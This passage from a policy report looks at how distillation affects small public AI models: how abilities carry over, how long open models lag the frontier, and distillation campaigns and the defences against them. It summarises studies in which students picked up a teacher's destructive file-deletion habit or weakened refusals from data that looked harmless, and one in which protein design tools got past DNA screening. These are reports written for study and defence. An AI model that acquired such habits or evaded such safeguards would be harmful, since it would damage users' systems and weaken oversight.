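The smallest student also shows how uneven distilled ability can be. It scored 28.9% on the AIME mathematics test, well above the 9.3% of GPT-4o, a widely used OpenAI model at the time that did not do R1's kind of long reasoning before answering. On the LiveCodeBench coding test, it scored about half as high as GPT-4o. *DeepSeek-R1* rightly presents the mathematics result as remarkable for a model of that size, but that result would have badly misled a company choosing a general assistant.

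### Skills carry over better than facts

Some of this unevenness may come from the difference between knowing facts and using them. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tests the two separately, using invented facts and questions that require combining those facts in branching structures. In one condition, the students already knew the facts, and the teacher could combine them in ways the students could not. After distillation, the students correctly answered an average of 81% of questions across four models when the structures were ones only the teacher had previously mastered. They also correctly answered 79% of questions with structures that never appeared in the distillation. Students of a control teacher without the skill correctly answered 0.7% of questions with those unseen structures.

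When the teacher instead knew facts that the students did not, the students picked up much less. One student, Gemma-2-2B, learned to recall about 33% of the facts. When a teacher had both the new facts and the new skill, its students picked up the skill but still couldn't reliably recall or connect the facts. These were artificial tests of one distillation method, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to commercial models. But the pattern is consistent with Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recalled knowledge.

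For many users this loss is tolerable. A small firm's assistant can look up a tax rule or search the firm's own records, so it mainly needs the skill to apply what it finds. A model is less reliable if it has no internet connection or works in a field where the user can't tell that a fact is missing. The same result is a problem for anyone who expects distillation to make a dangerous model safe, because distillation may preserve the danger if it lies in a skill rather than in obscure facts.

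### How much computing distillation saves

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in April 2026 that distillation could let a company get close to the broad abilities of a rival's stronger model with several times less computing power. "Close" here means that the distilled model keeps around 95% of the original's benchmark performance across many subjects. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and the conclusion weak.

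On MATH, the models distilled from R1 reached scores that would otherwise have required at least hundreds of times more pretraining compute. On GPQA, the saving was only several-fold. This gap is a reason to distrust any estimate based on one test. Epoch AI therefore also looked at Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving.

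The other evidence comes from OpenAI's mini models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled versions of the larger models. Epoch infers from their speed that they may have several times fewer parameters. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, which supports the claim that most everyday users don't need the strongest model. The result is weaker evidence about difficult work, because a person comparing two answers may not notice a subtle error in one of them, and the mini models do considerably worse on some other tests.

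These cases also involve different kinds of savings. Olmo 3 used fewer training tokens and the mini models had fewer parameters, and neither figure easily converts into an amount of computing saved. Developers may also optimise distilled models for well-known tests, making them worse at everything else. Epoch AI doubts that distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher matched its broad set of abilities.

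The analog mandate would allow students 20 to 200 times smaller than the original, and Epoch AI expects broad ability to suffer in part of that range. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* similarly reports that in Chinese industry, distillation preserves selected skills in cheaper systems but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Lambert offers a partial exception. He says Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than its larger Opus model, which he attributes largely to good distillation from unreleased versions of Opus. A smaller model can evidently beat a larger one already on sale, but this example doesn't show that it can beat its developer's best model.

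### Why long tasks are harder than the scores suggest

Most of these tests ask for one answer. An agent that repairs a payment system may have to read the code, find the fault, change several files, run the program and respond to new errors. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, the steps are independent and one failure ruins the task, then the chance of finishing is

$$P = p^n$$

The table is an illustration with invented success rates, not a measurement of any model.

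| Number of steps | 99% success per step | 95% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 8 | 92% | 66% |
| 32 | 72% | 19% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |

The weaker model keeps 96% of the stronger one's success rate on a single step but only 27% on a 32-step task. The stronger model's chance of finishing drops to half at about 69 steps, and the weaker one's at 13 or 14. For reliable models, doubling the error rate roughly halves the length of task they can manage. The 32-billion-parameter R1 student made about twice as many mistakes on MATH as its teacher. If its errors on the steps of a longer job followed the same ratio, it could manage jobs only about half as long, even though it kept 97% of its teacher's MATH score.

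Real tasks don't follow the formula closely. A model can run a program, detect a failure and try again, and a model that does this well will finish far more often than the table suggests. But an early mistake can also make later ones more likely. Song and Zheng describe a worst-case result for a student trained only on a teacher's demonstrations. If the student makes errors at a small rate $\epsilon$ in situations from those demonstrations, its total error over $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $\epsilon T^2$, because each error can lead to situations the student never trained on. Doubling the length of a task could then quadruple the total error. On-policy distillation can reduce this effect if the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes and the student can learn to do the same.

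The available measurements are consistent with this but don't isolate the effect of task length. The 7-billion-parameter R1 student kept 95% of its teacher's score on MATH and 57% on LiveCodeBench, where one wrong line can make a whole program fail. In the home-automation tests discussed earlier, local models fell behind only on code generation. That task may have been harder, though, and the comparison doesn't show whether distillation caused the gap.

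R1's students also had little chance to learn long jobs, because almost all of their training samples were single exchanges. *DeepSeek-R1* says this kind of data may have limited R1 itself in longer conversations. The methods of 2026 are better suited to long jobs, since DeepSeek-V4's teachers include an agent specialist. But Lambert argues that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and that another model's outputs can't replace those attempts. Generating them uses most of the computing power. A developer who wanted the public's small model to handle long jobs would probably have to pay for much of that training again, for a product designed to be weaker than the one it already had.

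## Whether dangerous abilities survive in small and narrow models

A small model that fails at long programming jobs might still spot a flaw in a single function or give good advice about a toxic chemical. Whether a public tier of such models would be safer than the frontier depends on which abilities they lose, and that can't be seen in average scores. R1's smaller students lost so much broad ability that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is optimistic in describing distillation as a way to transfer skills between models with "minimal performance loss". But nothing in basic distillation makes a student lose dangerous skills before useful ones.

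### Hacking skill learned from harmless work

OpenAI's models help customers write code and defend their systems. In an internal study published on 20 November 2026, OpenAI examined whether another model could become better at attacking systems by learning from this harmless work. It started every training run from the same pretrained student model and trained it on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version of the student saw the final answers, reasoning summaries and software tool use that customers normally see. Another version saw the teacher's exact reasoning, which OpenAI hides from customers.

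After this initial training, the version with the exact reasoning usually did better than the one that had learned from visible outputs, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the comparison used cybersecurity benchmarks and that OpenAI then trained the students further with reinforcement learning. After that, OKDIARIO reports, the version with the exact reasoning was ahead only with the most computation OpenAI tested, and the version that had learned from visible outputs did better with less.

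OpenAI concludes that hiding a model's reasoning can limit how much hacking ability others copy from it. The reversal at lower budgets weakens this result. OpenAI also ran the study itself and has a commercial reason to hide reasoning that its competitors want. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage for reasoning in general. After reinforcement learning, data that is easy to get from hosted models improved the student models as much as the full hidden reasoning did.

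How much the hidden reasoning adds matters less for a public tier, because a developer distilling its own model can use all of it. The bigger problem is that both of OpenAI's student models learned from harmless work, so a developer could leave every attack out of the training data and still pass on some of the skill that attacks require. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in chemistry, where training on harmless frontier outputs closed about 40% of the gap between an open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model on hazardous tasks.

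A student model's benchmark score can rise a great deal without providing uplift, though, if the model gives an attacker nothing that a textbook or an existing open-weight model wouldn't. These experiments show that harmless training data doesn't guarantee a harmless model, but not how small a model would have to be before its remaining skill stopped mattering.

### Small models and the Mythos flaws

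AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing software flaws, reported in April 2026 that small, cheap open-weight models had reproduced much of the analysis behind the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Claude Mythos Preview. All eight models it tried detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token. If small models could do what Mythos Preview did, keeping it from the public would have protected very little.

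But AISLE isolated the relevant FreeBSD code and showed its models only that, whereas Mythos Preview had worked from a program's full source code. Recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it among thousands of sound functions, partly because a model that searches everything has many more chances to raise a false alarm.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of which contain a serious flaw, and a model detects 80% of the flawed functions but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It will report four real flaws and about 500 false ones, so someone has to check roughly 126 reports for each real flaw. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the same search would produce about 14 reports, four of them real. A test that only shows models flawed code can't distinguish between these two cases, even though the second model would be a useful hacking tool and the first would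 mostly waste an attacker's time.

AISLE responds that the software around a model matters more than the model. A program can cut a codebase into pieces, give each piece to a cheap model, and run further checks on whatever looks suspicious. This claim is plausible and, if true, would weaken the case for restricting models by size, but AISLE sells this kind of software. To settle the question, someone would have to give small models and Mythos Preview the same untouched codebases and budget, then count the real flaws and false alarms.

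A more recent test goes beyond detecting flaws, but it also helps the models find their targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes how the Israeli firm A Security built web applications with 14 planted flaws each and realistic defences such as firewalls. Because the firm created the applications for the test, no model could have seen them in training. Seven models each ran the firm's four-agent attack system, working through the same 100 leads three times.

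DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. GLM 5.3, also open-weight, found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. These figures exclude some costs, including the cost of discovering the leads, so a complete search would cost more.

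The result is evidence against the hope that only closed frontier models can attack a website. It is weaker evidence about small models, because open-weight models can be enormous, and even weaker evidence about finding flaws without leads. A Security planted its flaws in medium-sized applications. Firefox is a much harder target, since its developers have spent many years looking for flaws.

Low cost has another consequence. An attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked, so he can try a weak model many times and keep the one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

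$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, but repetition does little for a model that almost never succeeds. On the Firefox test described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 hardly ever produced a working attack, unlike Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.6 is far stronger than the small models AISLE tried. The evidence suggests that small models can recognise many flaws when someone points them to the right place, but that turning a flaw in well-defended software into an attack still seems to need a model much closer to the frontier.

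### Narrow models in biology

A low score on general tests is even less reassuring for a narrow model. A protein design model that can't hold a conversation or write a program may still be among the best tools for designing proteins. In a 2023 paper, the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink distinguished the risks of such tools from those of chatbots. A chatbot might enable more people to attempt a biological attack, because it can explain what experts already know. A design tool is more likely to help people who are already trained, but it might let them make something more harmful than anything found in nature.

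The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an assessment that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools as having a high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. It also cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. The misuse rating is a judgement about what a tool could do in the wrong hands, and is not based on actual cases of misuse. Still, a rule that let the public have any domain-specific model would keep these tools publicly available, while a strict limit on general-purpose models would take away chatbots that are worse at biology.

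The clearest experimental evidence comes from tests of the software that companies making DNA to order use to check each order against known toxins and pathogens. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that open-source protein design tools could rewrite dangerous proteins so that some of this software no longer detected them. The team then worked with the software's makers on a fix, after which the programs detected on average 97% of the rewritten versions that seemed most likely to still work.

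In that study, narrow, freely available models opened a hole in an important defence despite their small size and ordinary purpose, but the defenders largely closed it without withdrawing the models. Because the study was done on computers, it shows that a design could get past a check, not that the protein would have worked or that a malicious person could have used it. Turning a design into a weapon still takes laboratory skill, equipment and materials. Those obstacles are a good reason not to treat every protein model as a catastrophe, though they protect much less against a well-equipped group than against an amateur.

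People can also use several models together. A public chatbot may be able to operate a design tool that its user doesn't understand, and each might look acceptable when a regulator tests it alone. Toh and Jain's scheme assigns a tier to each system, so a regulator would have to test likely combinations as well as individual models. Nobody could test every combination, because both models may already be on the user's own computer.

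### Habits that pass through unrelated data

A distilled model can pick up its teacher's habits as well as its abilities, even from data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12%. A student could acquire harmful tendencies in the same way. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student had started from the same base model.

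A little mathematics shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher is the base model with a small change $\Delta$ to its parameters. The student begins as an unchanged copy of the base model and takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on some input. That step is approximately

$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta^{\top}\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

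Here $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $J$ measures how the outputs on that input respond to each parameter. The second expression can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's overall change. Training on the teacher's numbers can therefore also move the student toward the change that produced the teacher's preference for owls. The argument covers only small changes, and it fails if the student starts from different parameters than the teacher did. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version.

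In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether a harmful habit could pass from teacher to student in the same way as an affection for owls. They trained a teacher model to delete files and close accounts even when it had milder options. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. Dang and colleagues discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything similar and trained a student on the rest. They then gave the student ambiguous problems, such as what to do about a suspicious file that it could delete or, for example, archive.

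They also trained two control students. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same problems as the destructive teacher, but with each deletion replaced by a reversible action. In one test, each model only wrote a plan. In another, it could investigate first, and its actions took effect in a simulated system.

| Model | Plans that chose destruction first | Simulations that ended in destruction |
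|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

Part of the effect in the planning test also appeared in the control students, so it didn't come from the teacher's destructive habit. All the teachers wrote short plans that called for immediate action, and a student that copies this style will sometimes choose deletion because it doesn't investigate first. When the models could investigate before acting, the control students behaved much more like the original model, but the destructive teacher's student still destroyed something in a third of the simulations.

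The habit passed on much more strongly in some training runs than in others. Three runs with the same models produced destructive first choices in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of plans. Dang and colleagues also withdrew two claims from their earlier, smaller experiments after larger ones failed to support them. Still, the effect appeared in every run with models of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. It was smaller and less consistent when a Qwen student learned from a Llama teacher, which fits Cloud and colleagues' finding about shared starting points.

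Adding a second filter didn't help. Dang and colleagues had another language model read the plans that had survived the word filter, and it flagged only one of 1,200. Students trained on the remaining plans were no less destructive. One possible explanation is that the word filter changed the mix of tasks. It removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans, depending on the run, so the remaining mix may have carried information even though each plan looked harmless. Dang and colleagues couldn't confirm this, and the habit also passed on in the larger models, where the filter removed much less.

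The student usually obeyed when a prompt explicitly forbade destruction, and its scores on general tests barely changed. A developer could therefore easily miss the problem and think the model was ready for release.

Refusals can erode in the same way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests, had it answer only harmless ones, and trained students on the answers. They measured how much of the teacher's change reached the student with the ratio

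$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{weakened}} - S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{weakened}} - T_{\text{original}}}$$

Each term is the percentage of 100 harmful requests that a model answered. $T$ stands for the teacher before and after it was weakened, and $S$ for students of the original and weakened teachers. If $\tau$ is 0, the student picked up none of the teacher's change, and if it is 1, the student changed as much as the teacher.

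With Qwen2.5, the strongest weakening raised the share of harmful requests the teacher answered from 4% to 92%. The weakened teacher's student answered 60% and the control student 6%, so $\tau$ was 54/88, or 0.61. Llama 2 was more resistant, and its student answered only 5% of the requests even when its teacher answered 45%. Past that point transfer rose abruptly, and $\tau$ reached 0.25 to 0.32. The 0.32 figure is less reliable because 19% of that teacher's answers to the test requests were garbled. König and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion parameters and used another AI model to judge the answers.

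No company would deliberately choose a teacher like these for its public model, but it may not know all of its teacher's faults, and reading the training data evidently won't reveal them. The risk is probably greatest when a developer makes the public model from a copy of the teacher, or combines several specialists that began as the same model, as DeepSeek did for V4. A small student trained from scratch is at less risk. In either case, it is sensible to test how the finished student behaves in ambiguous situations, preferably across several training runs, because Dang and colleagues' results varied so much.

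### Removing an ability on purpose

A student model's starting weights also matter when a developer wants to leave an ability behind. In the Korean experiments described earlier, Lee and colleagues started the student from random weights. They also took a model that already had the unwanted ability and trained it to imitate one that had never been trained on the relevant material, which should have been the ideal way to make it forget. A little retraining still brought the ability back, because the model's weights had kept much of what it had learned even though its answers had come to resemble the other model's.

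Lee and colleagues got similar results with arithmetic, where they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. This is encouraging because they removed skills, not just facts, while keeping closely related ones. Their method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the original training data. It made forgetting more durable on questions that stand in for knowledge useful in building weapons, though this was a harder test than the toy ones. Hacking would still be much harder to remove cleanly than long division, because it draws on almost everything a good programmer knows.

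A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering used less than 1% of the training computation. The filtered models did badly on questions about the missing subjects but showed no loss on unrelated tests.

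It was also hard to restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over 10,000 steps, and they resisted far better than models given safety training after their initial training. Earlier methods had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps. This is probably the most important result in the field for downloadable models, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

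But O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing facts when these appeared in the prompt, as they would if the model had a search tool. Filtering is therefore still a real obstacle for someone who doesn't know what to look for, but a much smaller one for someone who already has the right documents.

Later work on a narrow model was less encouraging. The makers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA released in 2025, had left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Later that year Black and colleagues retrained it on some data of the kind left out and recovered part of the missing ability. The retrained model was still not very capable. On one prediction task it scored 0.6, on a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect model earns 1.

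Distillation might also undo some of the filtering, if a developer filters the public model's training text and then distils an unfiltered frontier model into it. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this, because they trained their models on text that people had written, not on a stronger model's outputs. Hinton and colleagues' student recognised the digit 3 without having seen one in training, and Dang and colleagues' students learned to delete things by training on plans that never mentioned deletion. Suppressing the subject in the teacher first, as Lee and colleagues did, would be safer, but no experiment has yet tried this on a student and teacher of the sizes a real public tier would involve.

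These methods suit biology better than cybersecurity. Few users need a chatbot that knows how to make a virus more dangerous, so a developer can remove much of its specialised knowledge before most of them notice. Hacking skill is harder to separate from ordinary programming, and OpenAI's study suggests that harmless examples may be enough to teach part of it. A developer who wanted a public model to be poor at hacking might therefore have to make it worse at programming, which would lead many businesses to look for a better model elsewhere.

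## How long the public tier would stay behind the frontier

Some of those businesses would find a better model abroad, because Chinese developers publish strong open-weight models, which attackers can also download. A restricted tier therefore works only until someone outside it builds or copies an equally capable model. Most estimates from 2026 put that delay at four to seven months, but they measure different things and mostly concern models far too large for a public tier of small models.

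### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking the score of the best open-weight model and finding when the best closed models reached it. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, report an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026, up from the three months Epoch AI had found the previous October. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

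A difference of a month or two between estimates of the lag means little, because both the scores and their conversion into months are uncertain. Edwards and Emberson give the average gap as 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. In Epoch AI's table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, wide enough to include the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

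The lag may be somewhat longer for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on individual cyber tasks and simulated networks, and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that they performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. In November, Barry used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that the newer GLM-5.3 had reached the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The July and November ranges overlap and come from different tests, so they don't establish that the gap widened again after July.

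Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated that they trail closed ones by 4.4 months, using METR's measurements of the length of task a model can complete half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla also calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones within a year.

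Later scores point the other way. On the Artificial Analysis index, another combined measure, the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points at the start of September. By late November the gap was 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Closed models had improved, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging every generation of models by a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. On an old test, open and closed models may both score near the maximum, which hides the gap between them.

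The estimate of "up to nine months" comes from the same November article. It starts from a lag of three to six months and assumes that chip restrictions and defences against copying will lengthen it, but it gives no calculation. It also treats the gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier, represented by Claude Opus 5.5, as a gap in general intelligence, although Barry measured only cyber ability. Nine months is a plausible forecast, but no test has yet found a lag that long in general ability.

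Most of these estimates also measure the lag from the date a company releases its model to the public. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Mowshowitz accepts a case for a lag of four to seven months on GLM-5.2's core tasks, but only if one ignores its weaker generalisation and the Mythos class of models. He treats benchmark scores as a ceiling on how good an open model is. Leaving out Mythos is a serious omission for tiered access, because the restricted tier would consist of models like it. The lag is longer when measured against the best model that exists rather than the best one on sale.

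### Size and the lag

Open-weight models near the frontier are very large. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which people can often run on their own hardware, scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index in November, less than half of Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro is clearly ahead, though the index's points don't measure ability in equal steps.

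A public tier limited to small models would trail the best open-weight models as well as the frontier. Most people couldn't run Kimi K3 at home, but a criminal group could rent servers to run it, as could a business if the law allowed it. Unless other countries adopted the same limit, the rule would restrict law-abiding users more than the people it was meant to stop.

### How developers catch up

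Chinese developers do a lot of their own research. Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of original changes to its architecture. DeepSeek trained V4 on chips from Huawei and Cambricon, according to AI Central's *A week of new models*. DeepSeek's technical report puts V4-Pro three to six months behind the frontier.

Developers can also copy ideas without querying a rival's model. Outsiders replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full version. Chinese companies often publish their methods, so American developers can use them too. No restriction on customers would stop this copying, and keeping a model secret would only slow it.

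Computing power affects how much a developer can do with its own ideas or someone else's, and how much it gains from adversarial distillation. The Frontier Model Forum says that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and partly on the compute available to train it. A company with few chips can't make full use of a large collection of copied answers.

Sources dispute how much of the catching up comes from adversarial distillation. According to The Straits Times, a US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side estimated how long the lag would be without distillation.

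### The alleged campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. By September Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. The September figure comes from *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times.

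OpenAI described a smaller campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. It began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent up to 16,000 suspicious requests. OpenAI later found over 15,000 users with similar prompts and said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI believes people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign. But Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so data from the peak can't have contributed to it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI also said the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate.

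Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* reports that the Chinese government has publicly rejected the broader accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to contain Chinese AI. Chinese officials took a softer position at private meetings in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitments.

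The American companies can see the traffic on their own servers, but they are accusing competitors, and outsiders can't check their counts or attributions. The Chinese companies know what went into their models but have an equally strong reason not to disclose it.

Reuters found some independent evidence in November, when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and trained an Alibaba model on 10,750 bilingual examples. Alibaba researchers later described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the government documents contain no instructions for companies to copy American models.

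The review shows that training on the outputs of American models is widespread in China and that researchers describe it openly. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because a published project with 10,750 examples is tiny compared with the alleged campaigns, and the documents don't show how much Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 depends on copied data.

### Lambert's doubts

In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert responded to Anthropic's February accusations by estimating what the exchanges could have contributed. If each contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion, so he accepted that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training. But he thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on V4.

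Lambert doubts that distillation was crucial even for the other two. Its benefits are uneven, and developers still have to work out which answers help their own model and run large-scale reinforcement learning on their own chips. He sees access to a rival's model partly as a substitute for scarce computing power, so he expects limits on chip sales to matter far more than attempts to block distillation.

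Some of this is now out of date. The nearly 200 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in September would total 2 to 5 trillion tokens if they were as long as Lambert assumed, which is hard to dismiss. But some of those exchanges may not have been collected for training. Anthropic says that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period. Moonshot may have done this partly to serve those customers. Lambert's argument about reinforcement learning also holds no matter how many answers a company collects.

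### How well the new defences work

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, cites "early evidence" that new measures cut the data distillers harvest to copy its models by about 90 to 99%. Specifically, the company says distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

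The remainder could still be useful. A 99% cut would reduce Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens to between 1.5 and 4 billion, and DeepSeek trained six capable student models on roughly 4 billion tokens from R1. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's figure covers only reasoning and Lambert's covers whole exchanges, but it suggests that even a very effective defence might not stop someone from collecting a small, carefully chosen dataset.

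OpenAI reported in November that automated attackers in a test recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but in only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, Asianet Newsable reports. At the rates for earlier requests, 16,000 attempts would recover about 8,600 pieces of reasoning from the older model and 32 from the newer one. Real attackers may do better or worse than the automated ones, so the test can't measure how much data real attackers still obtain.

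Both companies' defences focus on hidden reasoning, but a competitor can still train on the answers that every customer sees. Javaheri and colleagues found that such data worked as well after reinforcement learning, which suggests that the defences may slow rivals much less than these percentages imply. Some developers have also bought records of other people's conversations with American models, which providers can't easily prevent.

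The defences can hurt ordinary customers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic puts its rate of false alarms below 0.1%, but since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests even when the customer receives no answer. The company admits it doesn't know how long its defences will withstand new techniques.

### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

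The best evidence that the defences have slowed a developer comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date, and one person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size.

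Another source said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot too. As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to use, Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's. The source expects Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027. Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases, but it expects a gap of twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

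That threat comes from a US rule that took effect on 19 November and requires licences for large amounts of advanced computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, so the new rule is a poor explanation for why Z.ai missed a November release. The source's claim about distillation is more believable because it implies something Chinese developers prefer to deny. But earlier chip controls were already in force, and a model four times the size of its predecessor could easily be late for ordinary technical reasons.

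The causes will be even harder to separate from 2027. A developer that loses both chips and copied answers can't replace one with the other, so the combined delay may be longer than either restriction alone would cause. If GLM-5.5 appears in the spring, supporters of chip controls and supporters of anti-distillation measures could both claim credit for the delay. A cleaner comparison would need a company that lost only chips or only copied answers. DeepSeek may come closest because it is moving to Huawei's chips, though it also reportedly has trouble with hidden reasoning.

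### Why every wide release teaches rivals

Nobody can distil a model by querying it if its developer never lets outsiders use it. Someone could still steal the weights or learn how the developer built it, but both are harder than querying it. A model restricted to twenty known customers is almost as hard to distil, because nobody could hide thousands of new accounts among them.

Competitors quickly try to copy public models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that when Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

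This gives a small public model an advantage over a safeguarded version of a strong one. The safeguarded version still answers millions of harmless requests at full strength, and OpenAI's study suggests that those answers can pass on some hacking skill. A small model's answers would pass on less. The policy would probably lengthen the lag if every leading developer followed it.

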